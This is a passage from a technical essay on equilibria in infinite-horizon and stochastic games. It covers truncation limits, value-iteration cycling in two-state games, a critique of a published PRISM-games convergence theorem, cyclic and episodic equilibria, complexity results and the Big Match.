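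That is also the only subgame-perfect division in the infinite game. Let M and m be the highest and lowest payoffs that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. A responder who rejects becomes the next proposer and can expect between 0.9m and 0.9M in today's terms. The proposer therefore gets at most 1 − 0.9m and at least 1 − 0.9M, so M − m ≤ 0.9(M − m). This implies M = m, and the two bounds then give M = 1/1.9. Solving this game with a distant cut-off therefore gives nearly the right answer and misses no other equilibrium.

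### The prisoner's dilemma: equilibria that exact solutions miss

Removing the action P from the earlier table of the twice-played game leaves a prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 4 if both play C and 3 if both play D, and a player who plays D against C gets 5 while the other gets 0. Suppose the game is repeated for ever with a discount factor of 0.9, and each player plays C until someone plays D and then plays D for ever. Continuing with C is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. Switching to D is worth 5 now and 3 in every later round, or 5 + 27 = 32. Nobody gains by switching, and playing D for ever after a deviation is also an equilibrium, so this trigger strategy is subgame perfect.

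Backward induction gives only D in every truncated version, because D is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game. The limit of these solutions is to play D forever, which is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinite game, as the theorem requires. Each player's payoff is 30.

The theorem also covers the cooperative equilibrium, but only with ε above zero. If the players follow the trigger strategy in a game of T rounds, the best deviation is to play D in the last round. This gains 1 in that round, which is worth 0.9ᵀ⁻¹ at the start, or 0.135 with 20 rounds and 0.001 with 66. The truncated trigger strategies are therefore ε-equilibria with ever smaller ε, and they converge to the cooperative equilibrium. No sequence of exact equilibria converges to it, because each truncated game has only one exact equilibrium.

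Radner had used ε-equilibria of this sort in 1980 to explain how firms with long but finite lives can collude. If players care about their average payoff per round, playing D in the last of T rounds gains only 1/T, so they may not bother. But a player who has reached the last round still gains a full 1 in that round by playing D. If we measure gains from the current round and ε is below 1, a pure-strategy ε-equilibrium must prescribe D in the last round after every history, and cooperation unravels as it does with ε = 0. The part of the theorem that recovers cooperation therefore depends on measuring gains from the start of the game.

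The same example shows that value iteration can miss an equilibrium with higher welfare. If discounting is replaced by a 0.1 chance that the game ends after each round, expected payoffs stay the same and Assumption 3 holds. Value iteration then gives D in every round, because that is the only equilibrium of every stage game. The players' payoffs sum to 60, compared with 80 under the trigger strategy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues conclude that their computed profile is the ε-equilibrium with the highest welfare, since the program selects the welfare-best equilibrium of each stage game. The welfare claim fails here because their strategies may depend on history, which allows the trigger strategy. The profile is still an ε-equilibrium, because playing D for ever is an exact equilibrium.

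### Checking one step at a time when there is no last step

The proof of the one-deviation principle for finite games fails for a deviation that changes infinitely many actions, because there may be no last change to undo.

The principle can fail even when one person decides alone. Suppose that at every step the person can stop, which pays 0, or continue, and that continuing for ever pays 1. If the plan is to stop at every opportunity, changing any finite number of actions still gives a payoff of 0. The plan therefore passes every one-step check, but it is not optimal, because continuing for ever pays 1. It is optimal in every truncated version of the problem if a person who is still going at the cut-off gets 0. Making T larger does not help, because d is 1 for every T.

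The one-step deviation principle holds again if the game is continuous at infinity. Suppose a player can gain g > 0 in some subgame by switching to a plan that differs from the original at infinitely many steps. By continuity at infinity, there is a step after which no change in play can alter a payoff by as much as g/2. If the player follows the new plan up to that step and then returns to the original, they lose less than g/2 of the gain. They still do better than under the original plan, and they now depart from it at only finitely many steps. The argument for finite games then shows that some single change also helps. For discounted games, it is therefore enough to check one-step changes at every history to verify that a plan is subgame perfect.

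Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger give a two-player version of the failure. The players take turns to stop or continue, and both always receive the same payoff. Stopping at turn w gives each player 1/w if w is even and −1/w if it is odd, and continuing for ever gives each player 1. Suppose player 1, who moves at odd turns, always continues and player 2 always stops. Play then ends at turn 2 with a payoff of 1/2. Player 2 cannot gain by continuing once, because stopping at the next chance gives only 1/4. But player 2 would get 1 by never stopping. The profile passes the one-step test but is not even a Nash equilibrium.

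They also prove that the principle needs less than full continuity. It holds if preferences are lower semi-continuous, which roughly means that an endless play can suddenly be worse, but not better, than the long finite plays that resemble it. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Horizon Extensive Form Games, Coalgebraically*, give the dollar auction as an example. Two players take turns either to pay 10 cents and continue or to quit, in which case the other player wins a dollar. Endless play is the worst possible outcome, because both players' losses grow without limit. What happens after any given step can matter enormously, but nobody is tempted to go on for ever, so a one-step check works. The check also works without any continuity if each player has an identifiable last decision.

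Capucci and colleagues require continuity only at each play separately, whereas the usual condition requires a single cut-off time that works for all plays. The two conditions are equivalent when each node has finitely many actions and payoffs are finite, so the difference matters little for the games here. They also examine an earlier proof by Abramsky and Winschel that seemed not to need continuity. Its notion of equilibrium amounts to passing the one-step check, which coincides with subgame perfection only if payoffs are continuous.

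A subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium can exist even when payoffs are discontinuous. If players move one at a time and payoffs are bounded and continuous, one exists for every ε > 0. Flesch and Predtetchinski (2015), in *Subgame-perfect ε-equilibria in perfect information games with sigma-discrete discontinuities*, extend this to payoffs whose discontinuities lie in a countable union of discrete sets of plays. In the stopping problem above, the payoff is discontinuous only at the endless play, and continuing forever is exactly optimal. Long-run averages depend entirely on the distant future, so neither the truncation bound nor Fudenberg and Levine's theorem applies to them.

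### Infinitely many actions

The limit argument used the fact that only finitely many histories come before any given step. This is not true if a firm can choose any price or a robot any angle, and an equilibrium may then fail to exist, even in a game with only a few steps and continuous payoffs.

Harris (1990), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves*, describes a greyhound race with three stages. Two gamblers each choose how much to contribute to an injection that both dogs receive. The dogs then choose their running times, and finally two referees each name a winner. Each gambler wants both referees to name a particular dog and wants to contribute as little as possible. With any positive injection, the dogs randomize, one finishes ahead, and both referees name the same winner, with the odds of a coin toss. With no injection, the dogs always tie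 and the referees have nothing to coordinate on. At least one gambler then expects to do worse than with a coin toss and would rather contribute a tiny amount. But there is no equilibrium, because whatever positive amount a gambler contributes, half of it would have the same effect.

Letting the referees see a coin toss after a tie solves the problem. Harris proves that public random signals at each stage guarantee that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists in a very large class of games with continuous payoffs, including infinite ones. Limits of ε-equilibrium paths, and of equilibrium paths on ever finer grids of actions, are equilibrium paths of the game with signals. The signals are unnecessary in games with finitely many actions, games in which players move one at a time without chance moves, and zero-sum games.

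He and Sun do without signals by using chance moves already in the game. They assume that whenever several players move at once, chance also picks something from a distribution in which every outcome has probability zero, as when noise shifts a robot's position by a random distance. Under this assumption, subgame-perfect equilibria exist for both finite and infinite horizons. They prove this by solving finite versions backwards, constructing the strategies forwards, and approximating the infinite game by finite ones. They cannot simply drop the condition, because Luttmer and Mariotti found a five-stage game with alternating moves and chance that has no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even when players can randomize.

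A program usually replaces a continuous range of actions with a grid, which is another kind of truncation. *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1986) treats both kinds of truncation together and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a game's equilibria to be limits of ε-equilibria of games with smaller strategy sets.

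## Why repeating the last computed step can fail: games whose solutions cycle

The truncation bound applies to players who follow every step of a computed plan. For goals without a deadline, PRISM-games instead returns the last-iteration strategy, which repeats the choices from the last iteration computed forever. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) describes a two-state game in which repeating these choices never produces an equilibrium, however long the program runs.

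Player 1 controls state 1 and player 2 controls state 2. Whoever controls the current state either keeps play there or sends it to the other state. Nothing is random or hidden, and the discount factor is 3/4. The table gives the rewards, with player 1's first.

| | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (player 1 chooses) | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2 (player 2 chooses) | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 earns most while player 2 keeps play in state 2. Player 2 earns most when player 1 sends play there, and player 1 can do so again only after player 2 sends play back.

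### Value iteration by hand

Only one player chooses in each state, so each round requires comparing two numbers per state. In round 1 nothing follows the move, so both players keep, and state 2 is worth 3 to player 1. In round 2, player 1 gets 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 from keeping and 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 from sending, so player 1 sends. That makes state 1 worth 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.75 to player 2. In round 3, player 2 therefore gets 0.75 × 3.75 = 2.81 from sending and 2.31 from keeping, so player 2 sends too.

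| Round | State 1: choice | State 1: values | State 2: choice | State 2: values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | 1, 0 | keep | 3, 1 |
| 2 | send | 2.25, 3.75 | keep | 5.25, 1.75 |
| 3 | send | 3.94, 4.31 | send | 1.69, 2.81 |
| 4 | keep | 3.95, 3.23 | send | 2.95, 3.23 |
| 5 | keep | 3.96, 2.43 | keep | 5.21, 3.43 |
| 6 | keep | 3.97, 1.82 | keep | 6.91, 3.57 |
| 7 | send | 5.18, 5.68 | keep | 8.18, 3.68 |
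| 8 | send | 6.14, 5.76 | send | 3.89, 4.26 |
| 9 | keep | 5.60, 4.32 | send | 4.60, 4.32 |
| 10 | keep | 5.20, 3.24 | keep | 6.45, 4.24 |
| 11 | keep | 4.90, 2.43 | keep | 7.84, 4.18 |

The choices in rounds 2 to 6 repeat in rounds 7 to 11 and every five rounds after that. The closest decision in each cycle is player 1's in the cycle's last round (rounds 6, 11 and so on), where keeping always beats sending by exactly 1/16, so the pattern does not drift. The values never settle either, and player 1's value for state 2 eventually swings between about 4.6 and 9.1.

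No round contains a tie, so the program's rule for choosing among equilibria makes no difference. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that from starting values of zero, no such rule makes the values of this game converge to those of its stationary equilibrium. They call games of this type NoSDE (pronounced "nasty") games: two-player games with two states, in which the players take turns, moves have no random effects, each player has at most two actions, and no stationary equilibrium is deterministic. In every NoSDE game, value iteration with the welfare-best rule fails to reach the stationary equilibrium's values, whatever the starting values.

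### No last round is an equilibrium

After any number of rounds, the last-iteration strategy is one of four deterministic profiles. In each of them, somebody gains a lot by deviating.

| State 1 / state 2 | Who deviates, and how | Payoff before | Payoff after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep / keep | player 1 sends, from state 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| send / keep | player 2 always sends, from state 2 | 4 | 36/7 | 8/7 |
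| send / send | player 1 keeps, from state 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| keep / send | player 2 keeps, from state 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Each deviation turns the profile into the one on the next line, and the last deviation leads back to the first profile. So the last-iteration strategy is never an ε-equilibrium with ε below 8/7, although no payoff in this game exceeds 12.

The game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, in which player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. State 1 is then worth 4 to player 1 and 16/3 to player 2, and state 2 is worth 16/3 to player 1 and 4 to player 2. Each player's probability makes the other indifferent between keeping and sending.

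Solving one stage game at a time does not find the equilibrium. In state 2's stage game, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to player 2, so every mixture is an equilibrium. The reason to choose 5/12 comes from state 1. Even if a program starts from the equilibrium values, it moves away from them immediately, because the welfare-best rule breaks the ties by sending in state 1 and keeping in state 2.

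Zinkevich and colleagues generalize this by showing that different games can have the same stage-game payoffs at equilibrium but different equilibria. Greenwald and colleagues give a family of examples in which player 1 earns x more for sending in state 1 and x more when player 2 keeps in state 2. The stage-game payoffs at equilibrium are the same for every x, but player 2 must send with probability 5/12 + x/3, which is 5/12 when x is 0 and 3/4 when x is 1. No procedure that uses only those payoffs can determine the right probability.

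### A published theorem to the contrary

Kwiatkowska and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their 2020 paper. They state three results for any pair of goals without a deadline, assuming the stopping condition holds.

- Proposition 1: the values from value iteration converge in every state.
- Lemma 7: after enough rounds, the last-iteration profile gives payoffs in the infinite game within any chosen ε of those that the time-indexed plan gives in the truncated game.
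- Theorem 2: for every ε > 0 there is a number N such that after N or more rounds, the last-iteration profile is a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium, and a welfare-best one.

The two-state game uses discounting, but their goals do not. Replacing the discounting with a 1/4 chance that the game ends after each step gives the same expected payoffs and makes the game satisfy Assumption 3, their stopping condition for rewards. Value iteration does the same arithmetic as before, so it produces the same cycle. Proposition 1 is false for this game, and so is Theorem 2 for every ε below 8/7.

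The same thing happens with probabilities in place of rewards. Suppose that when the game ends, each player wins a prize with probability r/3, where r is what that player would have earned in the step just played. Each player wants to maximise their own chance of winning. Every payoff is now 1/12 of what it was, Assumption 2 holds, and the choices still cycle. Whichever round the program stops at, one player can raise their chance of winning by at least 2/21, or about 9.5 percentage points.

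The error is in the proof of Proposition 1. Kwiatkowska and colleagues treat the n-step game as a one-shot game in which each player picks a whole strategy. They correctly show that the payoffs of these one-shot games converge uniformly as n grows, but this does not imply their conclusion that the payoffs of the selected equilibria converge as well. The investment game, in which three players put money into a pot that grows by a factor f, gives a counterexample. If f is 3 − 1/n when n is odd and 3 + 1/n when n is even, the payoffs converge uniformly to those at f = 3. But when n is odd, nobody invests and the gains sum to 0, while when n is even, everybody invests everything and the gains sum to a little over 60.

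Uniform convergence implies only that if the equilibria of some sequence of truncated games converge, their limit is an equilibrium of the infinite game, as in Fudenberg and Levine's theorem. In the two-state game, the plans for 5, 10, 15, … steps approach one equilibrium of the infinite game, those for 6, 11, 16, … steps approach another, and there are five such limits in all. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite Fudenberg and Levine for a similar convergence result in discounted games, but Fudenberg and Levine's theorem does not guarantee that the whole sequence converges, even in a discounted game such as the two-state game.

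Lemma 7 rests on Proposition 1. Its proof chooses N so large that the time-indexed plan and the last-iteration profile agree for enough steps, but in the two-state game they never agree for more than two steps in a row. The proof of Theorem 2 also relies on this agreement, without saying so, when it replaces deviations against the last-iteration profile with deviations against the time-indexed plan. For example, after 12 rounds the last choices are send and keep. No deviation from the 12-step plan gains anything in the truncated game, but player 2 gains 8/7 by deviating from send and keep repeated forever.

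The argument first appeared in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2018), and Kwiatkowska and colleagues repeated it for three or more players in 2020. Their longer 2020 paper does not cite the two-state game, and apparently no correction or reply has been published. Much of that paper is unaffected, including the results for zero-sum games, for goals with a deadline and for the time-indexed plan on the truncated game. But PRISM-games users should take Kwiatkowska and colleagues' warning about the accuracy of value iteration more literally than Theorem 2 suggests.

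### Their own counterexample, with an ending

Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a small game to show that value iteration can cycle, which is why they need the stopping condition. They attribute the cycling to the players' ability to stay in the game for ever. Two players again control one state each, and the player in control either stops the game or passes play to the other state. Stopping in state 1 lets player 1 reach their goal with probability 1/4 and player 2 reach theirs with probability 3/4. In state 2 the probabilities are reversed, so each player would rather the other one stopped.

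We can make this game satisfy the stopping condition by adding a 2% chance that each pass ends the game with nobody reaching a goal. In round 1, both players stop. In round 2, each player expects the other to stop next, so passing is worth 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735 and both pass. In round 3, each expects the other to pass back, so passing is worth 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.25 ≈ 0.24. That is less than the 0.25 from stopping, so both stop again. The rounds alternate like this forever, as they would with any chance of ending below 2/3.

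Neither result is close to an equilibrium. If both players always stop, either can gain 0.485 by passing. If both always pass, nobody reaches a goal, and either can gain 0.25 by stopping. The game does have a simple equilibrium, in which player 1 always stops and player 2 always passes. A program would find it if it updated state 1 first and used the new value immediately when updating state 2. But that is no longer backward induction on a truncated game, and it would not help in a NoSDE game, which has no deterministic stationary equilibrium.

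The passing game also shows a weakness in PRISM-games' stopping rule. The tool judges convergence by the sum of the two players' values, because different equilibria can split the same total in different ways. In the passing game, the sums alternate between 1 and 0.98, so this test would detect that the values have not converged. But suppose a pass ends the game with a probability of only one in ten million. The sums are then 1 and 0.9999999. A program that tolerates a change of one part in a million would stop after round 2, report values of about 3/4 and 1/4, and return the strategy in which both players always pass, which actually gives each of them 0.

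### When the last round is good enough

Repeating the last computed step works in zero-sum games, because Shapley's contraction argument shows that the values converge and bounds the loss from using the last round's choices. It also works in games where all players receive the same payoff, if the program picks the best joint action in every stage game. The value of a stage game is then the largest entry in its table. If no entry changes by more than d, neither does the largest, and the rest of Shapley's argument applies unchanged. Greenwald and colleagues list both as cases where value iteration converges to a stationary equilibrium.

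In other games, the last two rounds are enough to bound what a player could gain by deviating when the last round's choices are repeated for ever. Let c be the largest change in any player's value in any state between those two rounds. The last round's choices are an exact equilibrium of a game that stops after one step and then gives the players the values from the round before. If the players instead repeat those choices for ever, the true value of continuing differs from the value the last round assumed by at most c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). This difference is discounted by one step, so each player's payoff is within γc/(1 − γ) of the computed value. The same bound holds for the payoff from the player's best deviation, because no deviation was profitable in the one-step game. The gain from deviating is therefore at most 2γc/(1 − γ).

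With γ = 0.9 and c = 0.001, the bound is 0.018. Zinkevich and colleagues omit the factor of 2, which is correct if no value has fallen since the previous round, or if none has risen. If some values rise and others fall, the factor is needed because a player may gain by heading for a state whose value is rising instead of one whose value is falling.

This argument requires each player's own value to settle in every state, which can't be checked from the sum of the values, but it doesn't require the choices to settle. At the doorway with the adjusted objective, the robots might swap roles in every round while the values stay the same, and each round's choices would still make a good stationary strategy. So the gap in the proof of Lemma 7 wouldn't matter if Proposition 1 were true. In the two-state game, c is above 1.2 in every round, so the bound never falls below 7, which is large for a game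 where no payoff exceeds 12. Games that end by chance have a similar bound, with γ/(1 − γ) replaced by the longest expected time to the end.

### Keeping the whole cycle

If the choices repeat every five rounds, one solution is to keep the choices from all five. Zinkevich and colleagues define a cyclic equilibrium as a finite list of stationary profiles that the players use in order and then repeat, with no player able to gain by deviating at any point. A stationary equilibrium is a cyclic equilibrium of length 1. In their version for correlated equilibrium, a referee with a clock tells the players what to do at each stage.

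Value iteration works backwards, so the players have to go through the rounds in reverse. In the two-state game, they can use the choices from rounds 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8, in that order, and then repeat the sequence.

| Step of the cycle | State 1 | State 2 | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | send | keep | 6.10, 6.28 | 9.10, 4.28 |
| 2 | keep | keep | 5.19, 2.62 | 8.13, 4.37 |
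| 3 | keep | keep | 5.59, 3.49 | 6.84, 4.49 |
| 4 | keep | send | 6.12, 4.66 | 5.12, 4.66 |
| 5 | send | send | 6.82, 6.21 | 4.57, 4.71 |

If play starts in state 2, player 2 keeps it there for three steps and then sends it to state 1, and player 1 sends it back. Over these five steps, player 1 earns 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 and player 2 earns 1, 1, 1, 0, 3. Player 1 sends play back because, at that point in the cycle, player 2 will keep it in state 2 for the next three steps. One comparison for each state and step confirms that this is an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. Both players do better than in the stationary equilibrium, whichever state they start in. From state 1, players 1 and 2 get 6.10 and 6.28 instead of 4 and 5.33, and from state 2 they get 9.10 and 4.28 instead of 5.33 and 4.

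To find a cycle, the program looks for an earlier round whose values nearly match the latest ones. If the match is k rounds back and no value differs by more than c, the k profiles in between form an approximate cyclic equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than 2γc/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating. Zinkevich and colleagues again leave out the factor of 2. For a five-round cycle and a discount factor of 3/4, the bound is about 2c. In the two-state game, the mismatch shrinks by a quarter per round and falls below 0.01 at round 27.

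In any discounted game, the values stay within fixed limits, so a near match must eventually occur. This guarantee is weak in practice because, with four values between 0 and 12 and a tolerance of 0.01, it only ensures a match within about 2 × 10¹² rounds, and the resulting cycle could be nearly as long. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the welfare-best rule leads to an exact cycle after finitely many rounds in every NoSDE game. For other games, the time to reach a cycle and the cycle's length were open questions.

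They therefore tested value iteration on 36,000 random games in which two players took turns. The games had two to five states, two to ten actions, rewards between 0 and 99, a discount factor of 0.75 and deterministic transitions. They ran value iteration for 1,000 rounds on each game, and it settled into a cycle of at most 100 rounds in 99.99% of them. Nearly half of the games in which it did not find a stationary equilibrium had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. The rest had one that value iteration missed, as it does in the passing game.

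Failures were more common when both players moved at once. With ten states and three actions each, 26% of the games did not reach a stationary equilibrium under any of the selection rules tested. The rule that picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare still found a cycle about 99% of the time. Random games with deterministic transitions may not resemble the models that engineers build, but Greenwald and colleagues also report cycles in a grid game and in a pricing game between automated buyers and sellers.

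### Repeating a plan of fixed length

A simpler remedy is to keep the whole plan, with its separate choices for each step. In the two-state game, a player can collect at most 12 × 0.75ᵀ after step T, which is less than 0.01 when T is 25. The choices from all 25 rounds therefore form a 0.01-equilibrium of the infinite game as valued at the start, while repeating only the last round's choices leaves a possible gain of 5 from deviating.

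The plan runs out after step 25, and *Finite-horizon Approximations and Episodic Equilibrium for Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2023) proposes starting it again from the beginning. An episodic strategy depends on the current state and on the position within an episode of M steps, and an episodic equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in such strategies. Every finite discounted game has an episodic equilibrium, because including the position in the state turns episodic strategies into stationary strategies of a larger game.

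Sayin also bounds the error from repeating an equilibrium of the M-step game. The players ignore one thing when they solve that game, which is that the last state of one episode is the first state of the next. Let δ be the difference between the best and worst starting states, measured by a player's payoff over one episode. By steering towards a better starting state, the player can gain at most δ in each later episode. Valued at the start, that comes to at most

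δ(γᴹ + γ²ᴹ + γ³ᴹ + …) = δγᴹ/(1 − γᴹ).

For M = 25 in the two-state game, δ is 1.25 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, and the bound is below 0.001. For M = 5, the bound is 0.39 for player 1, but the true gain is 0 because the first five rounds contain the same choices as one full cycle, so repeating them gives exactly the cyclic equilibrium. For M = 1, the procedure repeats the choices of round 1 forever. The bound is then 6, and the true gain is 5.

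The bound applies to gains measured from the beginning of an episode. A player one step from the end may be able to gain up to γδ/(1 − γᴹ), which approaches 0 as M grows only if δ does. The weakness of truncated plans near their cut-off therefore recurs in every episode, but it is milder because the player can gain only the difference between starting states, not everything that comes after the plan. In zero-sum games where the players have mirror-image rewards, δ is 0 and the problem disappears.

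Both cyclic and episodic strategies need a clock that all players share. Two robots that start together need little more than a counter for this. A shared clock is harder to arrange for machines that join at different times or may lose count. A designer may also want one rule per state because such a strategy is easier to inspect.

### Why a strategy without a clock is hard to compute

Fink's theorem of 1964 guarantees that a finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium. The proof uses a procedure that takes values and a stationary profile and returns updated values and best replies in each stage game. A stationary equilibrium is a pair that this procedure can return unchanged. Because an indifferent player may mix in any proportion, the sets of best replies have no gaps, and a general fixed-point theorem shows that such a pair exists. In the two-state game, the pair consists of the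 probabilities 2/3 and 5/12 and the corresponding values. The fixed-point theorem doesn't provide a way to compute the pair, whereas Shapley's contraction for zero-sum games does.

Computer scientists have since shown that finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, much as a path with one known end must have another, but the path may be too long to follow. No known method solves the hardest of them in time that grows only polynomially with their size. A stochastic game with one state is a one-shot game played repeatedly, so finding a stationary equilibrium of a stochastic game is at least as hard, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes.

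*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that the difficulty does not come only from simultaneous moves. Approximating a stationary equilibrium to within a fixed accuracy is PPAD-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PPAD) even with two players who take turns and a discount factor of 1/2. The problem remains hard for coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser notion in which players may coordinate through a common signal but must decide whether to deviate before seeing it. In one-shot games, a linear program finds such an equilibrium quickly.

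Backward induction over enough steps easily computes the same looser equilibria if the strategy may depend on time. In games where players take turns, this is also true of Nash equilibria, because only one player chooses in each stage game. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. In the games for which Daskalakis and colleagues proved that a time-independent near-equilibrium is hard to find, backward induction finds a time-dependent one in a few dozen or a few hundred easy rounds. If value iteration always settled on a near-equilibrium within a reasonable number of rounds, it would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently.

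Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that approximating a stationary equilibrium is in PPAD, and found that extra structure in the rewards makes some turn-based games easy. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* showed that when two players take turns and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the problem is PPAD-hard for every approximation error ε below about 0.0006. These two-player games always have a stationary equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, such as 2/3 and 5/12. Some three-player games have only one stationary equilibrium, and its probabilities are irrational, so a program cannot write them exactly as fractions.

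Other research has looked for types of game that avoid this difficulty. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2023) studies games in which players interact in pairs along a network and their payoffs always sum to zero. Finding a stationary equilibrium is hard in these games too, unless the network is a star, with one central player connected to all the others. For other networks, the paper uses value iteration to compute strategies that depend on time.

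Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that computing these equilibria is PPAD-hard even when a single player controls all the movement between states and there are only two players with two actions each. They also explain that an argument like Shapley's is unlikely to work, because a suitable contraction would place all of PPAD inside another class of search problems, which complexity theorists do not expect.

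Farina and colleagues found that standard learning methods efficiently compute a coarse correlated equilibrium of these games if the players draw a common random seed at the start and use it to pick one stationary profile for the whole game. The problem becomes hard when the joint recommendation in each state has to depend on that state alone.

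## Games whose payoffs do not fade with time

With discounting, a long enough plan is nearly an equilibrium when judged from the start of the game, because payoffs after its last step count for little. A robot whose only goal is to arrive has no such reason to ignore the distant future, since arriving after a million steps is as good as arriving after ten. A player who cares about a long-run average ignores everything except the distant future. In either case, if the game also allows plays that never settle, so that the stopping condition fails, moving the cut-off later may not make the events after it matter any less.

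### Waiting for the other player to stop

The original version of Kwiatkowska and colleagues' passing game cannot end by accident, so passing carries no penalty. As before, the player who stops reaches their goal with probability 1/4 and the other player with probability 3/4. If both players pass forever, neither reaches a goal.

The two states mirror each other, so both players compare the same two numbers in each round of value iteration.

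| Round | Stopping gives the mover | Passing gives the mover | Choice | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | stop | 1/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | pass | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | either | 1/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | pass | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/4 |

The values swap like this forever. The last mover in a truncated game has to stop, because passing would leave them with nothing, so they get 1/4 and the other player gets 3/4. Adding one more step changes who moves last. The bargaining game alternated in a similar way, but there each extra round reduced the effect of the last proposal by a tenth, and here the effect never shrinks.

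The infinite game has no last mover and has two simple equilibria. In one, player 1 always stops and player 2 always passes, so the payoffs are 1/4 and 3/4 from either state. Player 2 can't get more than 3/4, and player 1 gains nothing by passing, because player 2 passes the move straight back. In the other, player 2 always stops and player 1 always passes. Both equilibria are exact, stationary and subgame perfect. Value iteration finds neither, because each equilibrium gives the two states the same payoffs, while the values it computes for the two states always differ.

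The tie in round 3 causes a further problem. Suppose play starts in state 1 and the truncated game has an odd number of steps, so that player 1 moves last. Player 1 gets 1/4 by stopping at any turn, so the truncated game has an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium in which player 2 always passes and player 1 passes at every turn except the last. As the horizon grows, these equilibria converge to the profile in which both players always pass, which gives each of them 0, although either could gain 1/4 by stopping. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem rules out such a limit only for games that are continuous at infinity.

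Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a second version in which stopping gives rewards of (1/3, 1) in one state and (2, 1/3) in the other, and the values again swap forever. In a third example, both players work together to maximise the same total reward, but some rewards are negative. The value of one state oscillates between 0 and −1, and the value of the other between 0 and 1.

### The Big Match

Long-run averages cause a different problem, even when two players have directly opposed interests. The standard example is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. Every day player 2 picks heads or tails and player 1 tries to guess which, earning a point if right. The game continues as long as player 1 guesses tails. The first time player 1 guesses heads, that day's result repeats forever, so player 1 earns a point every day if the guess was right and nothing from then on if it was wrong.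 Player 1 wants the highest long-run average of daily points and player 2 wants the lowest.

Player 2 can hold player 1's average to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin every day, because either guess is then right half the time. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives 1/2 as the value of the game for every fixed number of days, which we can check by backward induction. Suppose n days are left, including today, and the remaining n − 1 days are worth (n − 1)/2 points if the game is still open tomorrow. Player 1's total is then given by this stage game:

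| | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 guesses heads | n | 0 |
| Player 1 guesses tails | (n − 1)/2 | 1 + (n − 1)/2 |

Let p be the probability that player 1 guesses heads. The two columns are worth the same when pn = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/(n + 1) and a total of n/2. With three days left, player 1 should guess heads with probability 1/4 on the first day, 1/3 on the second and 1/2 on the third. The first guess of heads is then equally likely to come on day 1, 2 or 3, or never.

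So the average value is exactly 1/2 for every horizon. The strategies from the same computation are nearly worthless in the infinite game.

- Player 1 could repeat the first move of the 99-day plan, guessing heads with probability 1/100 every day. If player 2 always picks tails, player 1 wins 99 points on average, then guesses heads wrongly and earns nothing afterwards. The long-run average is 0.
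- Player 1 could follow the whole 99-day plan and then do something else. If player 2 picks tails for 99 days, the game has locked on a wrong guess with probability 0.99, so the long-run average is at most 0.01.
- As n grows, the first move approaches guessing tails every day. Player 2 can then pick heads every day, and the average is again 0.

No other rule based only on the date does better. For any such rule, there is a day after which the remaining chance of a first heads guess is below ε. Player 2 picks tails until that day and heads from then on. A heads guess before the switch is wrong and locks the game at 0. After the switch, player 1 keeps guessing tails, which is now wrong, except with probability below ε, so the long-run average is below ε.

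### Keeping score

Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 by reacting to player 2's past choices. In Renault's version of the strategy, player 1 keeps a score that starts at some number M, rises by 1 when player 2 picks tails, and falls by 1 when player 2 picks heads. When the score is s, player 1 guesses heads with probability 1/(s + 1)².

With M = 49, player 1 guesses heads on the first day with probability 1/2,500. If player 2 always picks tails, the score climbs and this probability falls so fast that player 1 has a 49/50 chance of never guessing heads and so earning a point every day. If player 2 always picks heads, the score reaches 0 after 49 days, so player 1 guesses heads, correctly, by day 50 at the latest.

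Renault gives a short proof for player 2's other choices. Renault counts an open game as worth 1/2, a game locked on a right guess as 1, and a game locked on a wrong guess as 0, then proves by induction on the number of days, in two cases, that from a score of s the expected worth on any later day is at least s/(2(s + 1)).

- Player 2 picks heads. With probability 1/(s + 1)² the game locks at 1, and otherwise the score falls to s − 1, from which the worth is at least (s − 1)/(2s).
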